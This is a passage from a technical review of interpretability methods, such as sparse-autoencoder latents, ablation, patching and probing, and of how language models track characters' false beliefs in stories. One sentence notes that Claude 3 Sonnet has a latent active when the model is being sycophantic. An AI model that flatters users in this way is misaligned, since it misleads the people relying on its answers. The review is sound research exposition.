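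Labels can also be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined latents from Llama Scope. One labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead, so the latent seems to track the letters "coff". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards, was active on a photographer's exposure settings. However, a different coffee latent worked well in English, German and Japanese, and one for sadness and regret also matched its label. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how common wrong labels are.

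Testing the "theory of mind" latent on the prompts about Anna's keys and on stories about outdated signs would be much more informative than relying on its label.

### The concept of belief and what Anna believes

Even an accurate feature label may leave out information that a study of social reasoning needs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system could also hold a complete proposition as a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

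The same problem arises when a model represents someone else's beliefs. Suppose one sentence is "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer and Ben thinks they are in the box" and a second is identical except that the names are swapped. Latents for Anna, Ben, belief, drawer and box should each be equally active in both sentences, so a list of these latents wouldn't show who believes what. The model needs that information to predict where Anna will look.

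An SAE could in principle have a latent for a single belief such as "Anna believes the keys are in the drawer", but even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, has too few to give every belief of this form its own. Just 1,000 names, 200 objects and 200 places make 40 million such beliefs. Chalmers rules out a separate latent for every proposition and expects models to combine representations of concepts instead.

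Researchers then have to find out how a model binds concepts. Chalmers points to work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to recognise names, another for countries and a third to detect which name went with which country. With these probes they could read out statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". For beliefs, such a method would also have to distinguish what a character believes from what is true in the story.

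Chalmers also warns against assuming that every interpretable latent represents a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but someone can flatter without thinking about flattery. Similarly, a latent that is active whenever a model works out what someone believes might reflect a step in that process, without representing the concept of belief or Anna's belief.

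Philosophers often explain what an internal state represents by what it correlates with, by how the system uses it, or by both. Ranking latents on matched prompts measures only correlation.

### Latents that only looked like reasoning

This kind of ranking has been tested most thoroughly on reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning latents by finding those active around words people use when they reason. The risk is that this finds latents that respond to the words rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to falsify such candidates, mainly in two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained to reason.

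They compared worked solutions and other explicit reasoning with general web text, split all the text into 64-token pieces, and took the 100 latents with the largest $d$ for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average $d$ of these latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Which latents were chosen depended heavily on the dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, two collections of reasoning text shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents.

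A candidate counted as a reasoning latent only if it was active on reasoning in many domains, inactive on other text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, and stable when the reasoning was reworded.

Ma and colleagues first tested each latent with token injection. They found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into text that contained no reasoning. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start or inserting a short phrase, and used whichever had the largest effect. If the latent tracked reasoning, inserting "Wait" or "Let" shouldn't have raised its activation much.

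In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the inserted words activated 59–94% of the latents. The final version gives 45–90% for the main models and 43–56% for two Gemma 2 models. These figures include small effects; the share with large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8) was 23–66% in the main models. In one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, the inserted words raised the latents' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning.

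In the second test, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent that had passed the first test detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that value. Gemini had up to ten attempts, wrote five new texts of each kind per attempt, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind.

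None of the 248 latents tested in the main models passed, nor did any of another 117 in Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models. One latent that was active on plans for solving problems was also active on directions for tourists when they were phrased like "To reach the ruins, tourists first need to". Another was active on text about someone who "first comprehensively stocked the break room".

Some of the paraphrases are less convincing. One turned step-by-step reasoning about an answer into plain statements about the benefits of machine learning in healthcare, where a reasoning latent should arguably stay inactive. The test is also very strict, since a useful but imperfect latent could fail three times in 50 attempts. Worked solutions differ from web text in many ways, so well-matched prompts might produce better candidates.

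Ma and colleagues also steered the model with each of the top three latents from one layer. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. These drops are weak evidence about whether the model uses the latents to reason, because each direction was added at twice its highest natural activation, which could disrupt the model even if it did.

They don't conclude that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. A latent could respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it, or the reasoning could be spread across many latents. But we can't tell what a latent represents just from a large difference in its activation between two sets of texts.

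### Why sparsity favours a fixed phrase

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose an activation has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a fixed cue, such as the word "Let", and always lies along the direction $v_1$. The second part, $g$, is the reasoning itself. It takes a different form each time, so $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE has the best possible dictionary, with one latent for each of the $k$ perpendicular directions.

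With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best reconstruction moves each value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller values to zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and the reasoning has 100 directions. The cue's value shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning is just as large in total, but its individual values are typically about 0.1, so about 95% of them fall below the limit of 0.2 and are removed. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared size and only about 1% of the reasoning's.

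TopK has a similar bias. If it can keep only $K$ latents, it captures a share of the reasoning at most roughly proportional to $K \log k / k$, where $k$ is the number of directions. For fixed $K$, this bound approaches zero as $k$ grows.

The result assumes that reasoning has no direction of its own. If a model used one direction for "this character is mistaken" in every story, an SAE could capture it as easily as it captures a word. The argument therefore applies to beliefs only if the model represents them differently from one story to the next. It also leaves out some of what happens in training.

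### Latents for stories

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) applies most of this procedure to a subject closer to ours, narrativity, which is the degree to which a text is like a story. It defines narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings are for agency (how far a passage centres on consistent characters who act and experience things), event sequencing (how clearly one event follows another) and world building (how easily a reader can imagine the setting).

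They had language models' ratings of 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, including fables, memoirs and legal texts. Using existing SAEs for every layer of three models, they averaged each latent's activation over each passage and kept the latents whose correlation with narrativity was at least 0.5. They then assigned each latent to the dimension it correlated with best.

For validation, they used 394 other passages with human ratings. They removed all the selected latents together and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each passage. If the latents matter specifically for stories, the predictions should worsen more on more narrative passages. As a control, they removed ten random sets of latents of the same size.

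| Model | Latents selected | Share assigned to agency | Correlation between damage and narrativity | Same, for random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 34% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,529 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,211 | 34% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The latents matter more for stories than for other texts. Removing them also lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story by 11.6 percentage points in Gemma and 7.1 in Llama, compared with 2.6 and 0.7 for random sets. Accuracy on elementary science questions fell by only 0.5 points in both models. However, Liu and colleagues matched the random sets only for size. A random set may contain many latents that are rarely active or belong to less important layers, so removing it would do less harm.

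The agency latents were not separate from the event latents. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who hit a pothole, but without the agency latents it gave general repair advice. Removing them lowered Llama's agency ratings by 2.38 points and its event ratings by 2.02, while removing the event latents lowered the event ratings by only 1.59. The two groups were almost the same size (416 and 414 latents), so size doesn't explain the difference.

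Some of the best-correlated latents had labels unrelated to stories. One in Gemma, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", had a correlation of 0.86. Latents with nearly the same label ended up in all three dimensions. Stories may have more and shorter sentences than legal texts, and averaging over the whole passage favours latents that respond to such differences. The labels could also be wrong, as with the coffins.

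Genre is another likely explanation. When Liu and colleagues compared passages only with others of the same genre, the selected latents' typical correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.29. Part of that drop is unavoidable because almost all fables are very story-like, which leaves little variation to track. In historical writing, which varies more, the correlation was 0.42–0.45. The latents therefore track something beyond genre, but much more weakly than the original threshold suggests.

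### Look-alikes in a social study

Researchers could easily mistake an agency latent for a social one, because false-belief stories have characters and most control texts don't. They should therefore compare stories with other stories that have the same characters and about the same number of events. Liu and colleagues' ratings measure how prominent a character is, and Anna is equally prominent whether or not she saw Carl move the keys.

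Names are a problem because many latents respond to a word whatever it means in context. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with two senses and found that 18–32% of the latents active for a word, depending on the layer, did not distinguish between its two senses. An SAE with four times as many latents did no better, at 22–33%. A latent for "Anna" could likewise be active regardless of what she knows, so each name should appear equally often in every role.

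Pronouns can mislead in the same way, especially in research on self-models. Several of Ma and colleagues' supposed reasoning latents responded to "I" followed by words like "need" or "should". A comparison between a model's own replies and other people's messages would probably find such latents too. Li and colleagues' use of identical messages in every role helps avoid this problem. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) shows that a small set of latents can identify a word's grammatical class with 88% accuracy, compared with 54% for a control with random labels. If one set of prompts has more pronouns or verbs than the other, some latents will differ between the sets for that reason alone.

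In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) tested two families of open models and found that "thinks" made them more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character whose belief was true. This makes sense, since people often say "Anna thinks" when they suspect that Anna is wrong. The prompts about the keys use "thinks" in every ending, so the verb can't separate the two groups, but a latent might still depend on it. A candidate latent should therefore also work without "thinks", as in the ending "Anna looks for the keys in the".

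In all four prompts about the keys, the mistaken character is named first. A latent that detects when the ending repeats the story's first name would therefore separate false beliefs from true ones perfectly. To rule this out, half of the stories should begin with the character who stays. In some stories, the character who leaves should watch Carl through the window, because otherwise a latent for having left the room would pass every test.

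## How a feature is removed and the effect measured

Suppose a latent is active when Anna is mistaken about the keys, in many wordings and plots, and inactive otherwise. The model might still not use it to answer. To test this, researchers remove the latent's contribution from the residual stream, run the later layers on the edited activation and see whether the answer changes. They can remove the latent in several ways, which can give different results.

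### Subtracting, replacing and projecting

The gentlest edit subtracts what the latent adds to the reconstruction. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, the edited activation is

$$x_{\text{sub}} = x - z_i d_i$$

This keeps the reconstruction error. The alternative is to replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the latent:

$$x_{\text{rep}} = \hat{x} - z_i d_i$$

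This discards the reconstruction error. A third method, projection, ignores the latent's value and removes everything that lies along a direction $v$ of length one. To remove a subspace, researchers use a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one:

$$x_{\text{proj}} = x - (v \cdot x)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\text{proj}} = x - VV^{\top}x$$

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how these differ. The activation (2.6, 0.8) contains two units of $d_1$ = (1, 0), which represents "this character is out of the room", and one unit of $d_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), which represents "this character has not seen the move". With an L1 penalty, the latents were 1.875 and 0.875, and the SAE rebuilt (2.4, 0.7). Removing the second feature perfectly would leave (2, 0).

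| Edit | Edited activation | Units of "out of the room" | Units of "has not seen the move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| Subtract the latent's contribution | (2.075, 0.1) | 2 | 0.125 |
| Replace with the edited reconstruction | (1.875, 0) | 1.875 | 0 |
| Project out $d_2$ | (1.28, −0.96) | 2 | −1.2 |

Subtraction leaves an eighth of the feature behind, because that part was in the reconstruction error. Replacement removes all of it but also weakens the other feature. Projection removes 2.2 units, although the feature contributed only one, because the two directions overlap. This leaves a negative amount of a feature that is normally either present or absent.

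Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can do great damage even if no latent is removed. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions. In one, OpenVLA, inserting the reconstruction reduced task success to 0% at every layer except the last. OpenVLA selects its movements from a fixed list, so a small error can make it select the wrong one. Anyone who removed a latent at one of the affected layers and compared the result with the unedited model would mistake the SAE's errors for the effect of removing the latent.

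The fair comparison for $x_{\text{rep}}$ is therefore the complete reconstruction $\hat{x}$, since both lack the same error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to measure how a latent changes the scores of individual words, but keeps the error when measuring accuracy on a task.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

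Subtraction and replacement both set the latent to zero. A researcher can also give it another value $a$:

$$x' = x + (a - z_i)\,d_i$$

In mean ablation, $a$ is the latent's average over many prompts. In resample ablation, $a$ is the latent's value on another prompt, and the researcher averages the effect over many draws. If the mean in the example is 0.4, the edited activation is (2.315, 0.42). If a resampled value is 1.2, the activation becomes (2.795, 1.06), which contains more of the feature than before. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two versions of resampling. One draws a new value at every token, and the other does so only where the latent is already active, so that it never turns the latent on at a token where it was off.

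Zero seems the natural choice, but it doesn't always mean "no information". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these edits on one scale. Take two matched prompts on which a unit has the values $a$ and $a'$, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the unit to $v$ on the first prompt gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

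A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, which favours neither, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. Suppose a latent's value is 3 when Anna's belief is false and 1 when it is true. Setting it to zero in the false-belief story gives a dose of −2, well past the −1 that matches the true-belief story. If the two values are 3 and 2.8, the dose is −29. If the latent is inactive in the true-belief story, zero is that story's value, so the dose is −1. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but its dose also varies from pair to pair.

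### Where to edit and what to measure

The layer and token matter because information may be in the residual stream at only a few layers or only one position. In a well-studied example, a sentence first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small correctly completes it with "Mary", and to do so it represents whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a single direction that carries this information in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

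Wu and colleagues patched one direction at the last token, just after layer 8, and got the expected answer about 70% of the time. One layer earlier the figure was about 11%, and at earlier tokens it was close to zero. Ablating in the wrong place would have shown no effect. For the story about Anna's keys, researchers could edit every token from the point where she leaves and try several layers, but larger edits are more likely to impair the model generally.

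Removing one latent at a time can miss information that several latents share. Removing them together avoids this, but doesn't show which ones matter.

The choice of output measure can matter just as much. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. The difference between the scores, or logits, of the two possible answers is a more sensitive measure. In the sentences about Mary and John, this difference averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. If an ablation halves the difference, the correct name is still almost six times as likely, so accuracy may not change.

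The logit difference, the more sensitive measure, can also exaggerate an effect. Wu and colleagues point out that if a model's probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, even though the model still favors the correct name. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components may contribute to an answer, and that three components with an effect of 50% each would together reliably change it. Reporting both measures avoids having to choose between them.

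### Controls, and a test that removed nine latents

Almost any large enough edit will harm a model, so the effect of removing a feature has to be compared with the effect of a control edit. One control subtracts a random vector of the same length as $z_i d_i$ at the same token. This test is easy to pass because, in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. A stricter control removes other latents that are active about as often and as strongly. Liu and colleagues' study of stories lacked this control.

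Neither control shows that the damage is specific to one ability, so researchers should also test unrelated tasks, as Li and colleagues did with arithmetic, and ideally look for a double dissociation.

Hoang and colleagues used the stricter control in July 2026. They worked with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, such as "find" for the pair "produce" and "smell". The model then sees a list containing one of these groups among irrelevant words and has to give that group's label. Since the words and labels are arbitrary, the model can't rely on facts it learned in training.

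They selected latents that were active at the last token in at least 90% of examples, and also checked that this held across differently constructed prompts. They then set all the selected latents to zero at that token, kept the reconstruction error, and tested only examples that the model had originally answered correctly. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for frequency and strength. These are the results for the TopK SAE:

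| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a group of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Copy from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Removing nine latents out of 65,000 cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active latents had little effect. Removing the selected latents also lowered accuracy more than removing their controls in every other combination of task and SAE, although the drop was sometimes small. For the ReLU SAE, removing 25 latents reduced accuracy on the labelling task only to 76.5%. The model and the task were the same, so the size of an ablation effect partly reflects how the SAE divides up the activation.

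Four of the nine latents were also among the five selected for copying, so the nine are not specific to labelling words. They may support something more general, such as finding relevant information earlier in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues note that their results don't show that each latent is necessary on its own.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can have little effect even if the model normally relies on what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have made a network robust to missing parts.

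Ahmad and colleagues argue that no backup has to switch on. They gave four chat models true and false statements that differed in a single detail, and found that one or two neurons carried 53–57% of each model's preference for the correct verdict. Some later units normally opposed those neurons, and this opposition shrank in proportion when the researchers reduced the neurons' signal. A dormant backup would have stayed flat until the reduction reached some threshold, then risen. Of the 81 later units the neurons could affect, 68 responded linearly to the change in signal, and 52 of those normally opposed the neurons.

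A counterweight makes an ablation underestimate a feature's contribution. If a belief latent adds 5 to the score for "drawer" and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, removing the latent lowers the score by only 3. At larger doses, some counterweights began to support the correct verdict, including one in Gemma that went from −2.1 to +3.9 on the researchers' measure of support. The linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activations, and the main experiments covered only one kind of question. The explanation also worked for seven of ten attention heads tested in GPT-2 Small, all of them counterweights.

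Layers also partly cancel each other during normal processing, according to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In five of seven model families, what each layer added to the residual stream tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer reversed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar, especially early in the network.

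They suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last token of the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They haven't tested this idea directly. If it is right, an SAE could find a latent for a belief that the next layer would remove anyway. Removing that latent would have little effect, even though its label was accurate.

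### Activations the model would never produce

An edit can also cause the opposite error by changing the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In the two-dimensional example, the feature amounts are never negative, so the second coordinate of a natural activation is never negative either. Projection made it −0.96. A later neuron that responds only to negative values of that coordinate would be inactive on every real story, but the edit would activate it.

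Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A if any of them is active. Natural examples of A activate the first or second unit, and examples of B activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B examples makes the network classify them all as A, but one of them is classified this way only because the edit activates the third unit, which no natural example activates. Moving the edited activation back into the natural range of class A removes the effect.

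They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, push the activations of real models outside their normal distribution. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. The shift can also go unnoticed, because an edit may have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. They recommend measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts.

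### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe a related problem that can occur when patching a direction. Their example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, so the output always equals the input. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. It does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero, so $h_3$ alone determines the result.

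The direction halfway between the first two is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching it from a run with the input 5 into a run with the input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if this direction carried the input. But the output changed because, through the patch, a difference in the irrelevant first value activated the dormant second one. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Projecting this direction out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as it would if the third value were removed.

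In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside the MLP of layer 8. Patching it reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar correction.

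Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that representations naturally extend into directions that later weights ignore, so the test would reject good directions too. Even the third value in the small network fails the test. They calculate that the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 after the part that the output weights ignore is removed.

That number depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because in both cases the remaining part points along (0, 2, 1). The test can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network, so the toy example is weak evidence.

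The GPT-2 evidence is more useful. Wu and colleagues say the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that works well, so they disagree mainly about how to interpret the weak MLP direction.

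Removing a feature is somewhat less likely to give a misleading result when the SAE was trained on the residual stream. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have added at a token, so no signal at that position can bypass the edit, as it can when researchers edit an MLP. The risk is greatest when an algorithm chooses a direction because patching it has the desired effect. Researchers should test such directions on new prompts and check whether later layers use them.

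### Necessary and sufficient

Removal tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether adding it is sufficient. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. If two latents each encode that Anna missed the move, adding either one might produce the answer "drawer", but removing only one might change nothing. A latent for Anna's name could be necessary for answering every question about her, but adding it to a story would not give her a false belief.

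To change Claude's behaviour by steering, Templeton and colleagues sometimes had to raise a latent to as much as ten times its highest natural activation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that later layers may counteract smaller additions, since the correction they measured began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution. But steering this strongly takes the model far outside its normal range.

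Hoang and colleagues found that latents can be necessary as a group without being individually useful for steering. They removed each latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next words. Of the 239 latents selected across their four tasks and three SAEs, only three changed the scores in a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, where the same operation has to produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Latents for facts about cities had more structured effects, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction.

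A latent for false beliefs would probably behave like the copying latents. Removing it should make "box" more likely if Carl moved the keys to the box, and "drawer" more likely if he moved them to the drawer. Averaging the change in the score for "box" over all stories could therefore give zero even if the latent affected every answer. Researchers should instead measure how far each answer moves from where Anna thinks the keys are towards where they really are.

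## How models track what another agent believes

Several research groups have studied what inside a language model makes it answer "drawer" when Anna has missed the move, mostly using probes, patching and steering rather than SAEs. Their results indicate which steps a model goes through, and so which latents are worth looking for with SAEs.

### Probes for a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether a statement about a story was true and whether the main character would believe it. The stories came from BigToM, a dataset in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers added a statement to the end of each story, in this case about the milk,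 and recorded every head's output at the last token.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Milk named in the statement | Is the statement true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat | no | no |
| No | almond | yes | no |
| No | oat | no | yes |

Many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

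The table suggests why the two differ. Whether the statement is true depends only on which milk it names, so a probe can succeed by detecting the milk that the story introduced last. Noor's belief depends on both the milk and what she saw. If a head carried these facts only as separate signals, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. A score above 80% therefore suggests that the head's output combines them.

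In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories to probe the residual streams of 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes for the truth were 95% accurate even on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. A model that small can hardly follow the plot, so its probe probably used the shortcut. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is almost as large but was trained on about a seventh as much text. Chat training raised the accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter model by 29 percentage points.

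When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes weren't simply flexible enough to fit anything. They conclude that the belief representations are not by-products of spurious correlations, but this control can't show that, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to any misleading property that normally correlates with them.

The belief probes were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Their accuracy fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from another story. It even tended to fall when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Probes for the truth stayed at about 95% accuracy or above. An SAE latent for beliefs could be just as fragile, so researchers should test it with irrelevant text in the prompt as well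 as with new plots.

To find out whether models use these directions, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the best probes and changed each head's output $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction from the probe, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They measured how often the models chose the correct answer from two options, and how often they did so for both versions of a story.

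| Model and edit | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "Noor believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, "Noor believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, "Noor believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction for Noor's belief alone had almost no effect, although probes could decode her belief from the heads. The direction that separates her belief from the truth doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. In DeepSeek, however, it raised the share of stories with both answers right by only one percentage point. There the edit mainly shifted the model towards the outdated answer, which is right if Noor missed the swap and wrong if she saw it. An increase in false-belief accuracy alone could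 therefore reflect this shift rather than better reasoning.

### Following one story through the model

Probes don't show how a model works out what a character believes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

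The model appears to label each character, container and drink by the order in which it occurs. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the containers (bottle, cup) and drinks (beer, coffee) are numbered the same way. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup alongside the ID of the drink. This links the three without a special representation for "Carla believes the cup contains coffee".

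To answer the question, the model has to find this information again, in a step called the binding lookback. An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and attends most strongly where their dot product is largest. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their IDs reach the final token and form part of the query there. The matching IDs at "coffee" form part of the key. The head therefore attends to "coffee" and retrieves the drink's ID, which means roughly "the second drink".

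In the answer lookback, the model then uses the ID to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee" itself. Having two stages makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right. The earlier tokens are processed before the question appears, so the model stores their information under an address that later tokens can use to retrieve it.

A patching experiment separates the two stages. In a second story, Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with something else. The answer to the question about Carla's cup is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from this story into the original one. If the copied vector contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only "the first drink", the model should answer with the first drink in the original story, "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

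Both things happened, at different depths. When the researchers patched a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to replace the ID with the word between layers 52 and 56. Similar experiments located the earlier steps:

| Tokens patched | Layers with a clear effect | Information they appear to carry |
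|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects | 20–34 | their own ordering IDs |
| Drinks | 33–38 | IDs of the character, object and drink |
| Final token | 34–52 | ID of the drink to retrieve |
| Final token | after 56 | the drink itself |

The effect in the first row appears only if the drink tokens keep their original activations. Otherwise the patch changes both the stored IDs and the IDs used to look them up, so the two still match and the answer stays the same.

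If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model also has to update Bob's belief. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about what Bob can see and later uses that ID to retrieve information about Carla. They patched activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't, and checked whether the answer about her cup changed from "unknown" to "coffee".

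Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because a visibility ID patched in only one place has no match in the other. It is less certain what information the model retrieves about Carla. It may be her ordering ID, but two-character stories aren't enough to tell.

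In these stories, no character holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in Carla's cup or doesn't, so the model never has to keep an outdated belief separate from the facts. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs. But much of the mechanism could work for any text that describes several things with several properties. The same two lookbacks could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't a question about belief.

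### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

In a later study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland directly tested whether such mechanisms are specific to minds. They compared beliefs with photographs and computer code, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Its owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, either while Alice watches or after she has driven away. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves.

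The code version replaces the story with a short Python program that makes a list `b` from a list `a` and then changes one element of `a`. The model has to give the value in `b`. If `b` is a copy, it keeps the old value, just as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move. If `b` is another name for the same list, it has the new value.

The researchers first looked for attention heads that carry information about whether a representation no longer matches the world. Suppose Alice doesn't see a truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she would look for it on Elm Avenue. In a matched prompt, she sees the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would look there too. The researchers copied one head's output at the final token from the matched prompt into the original.

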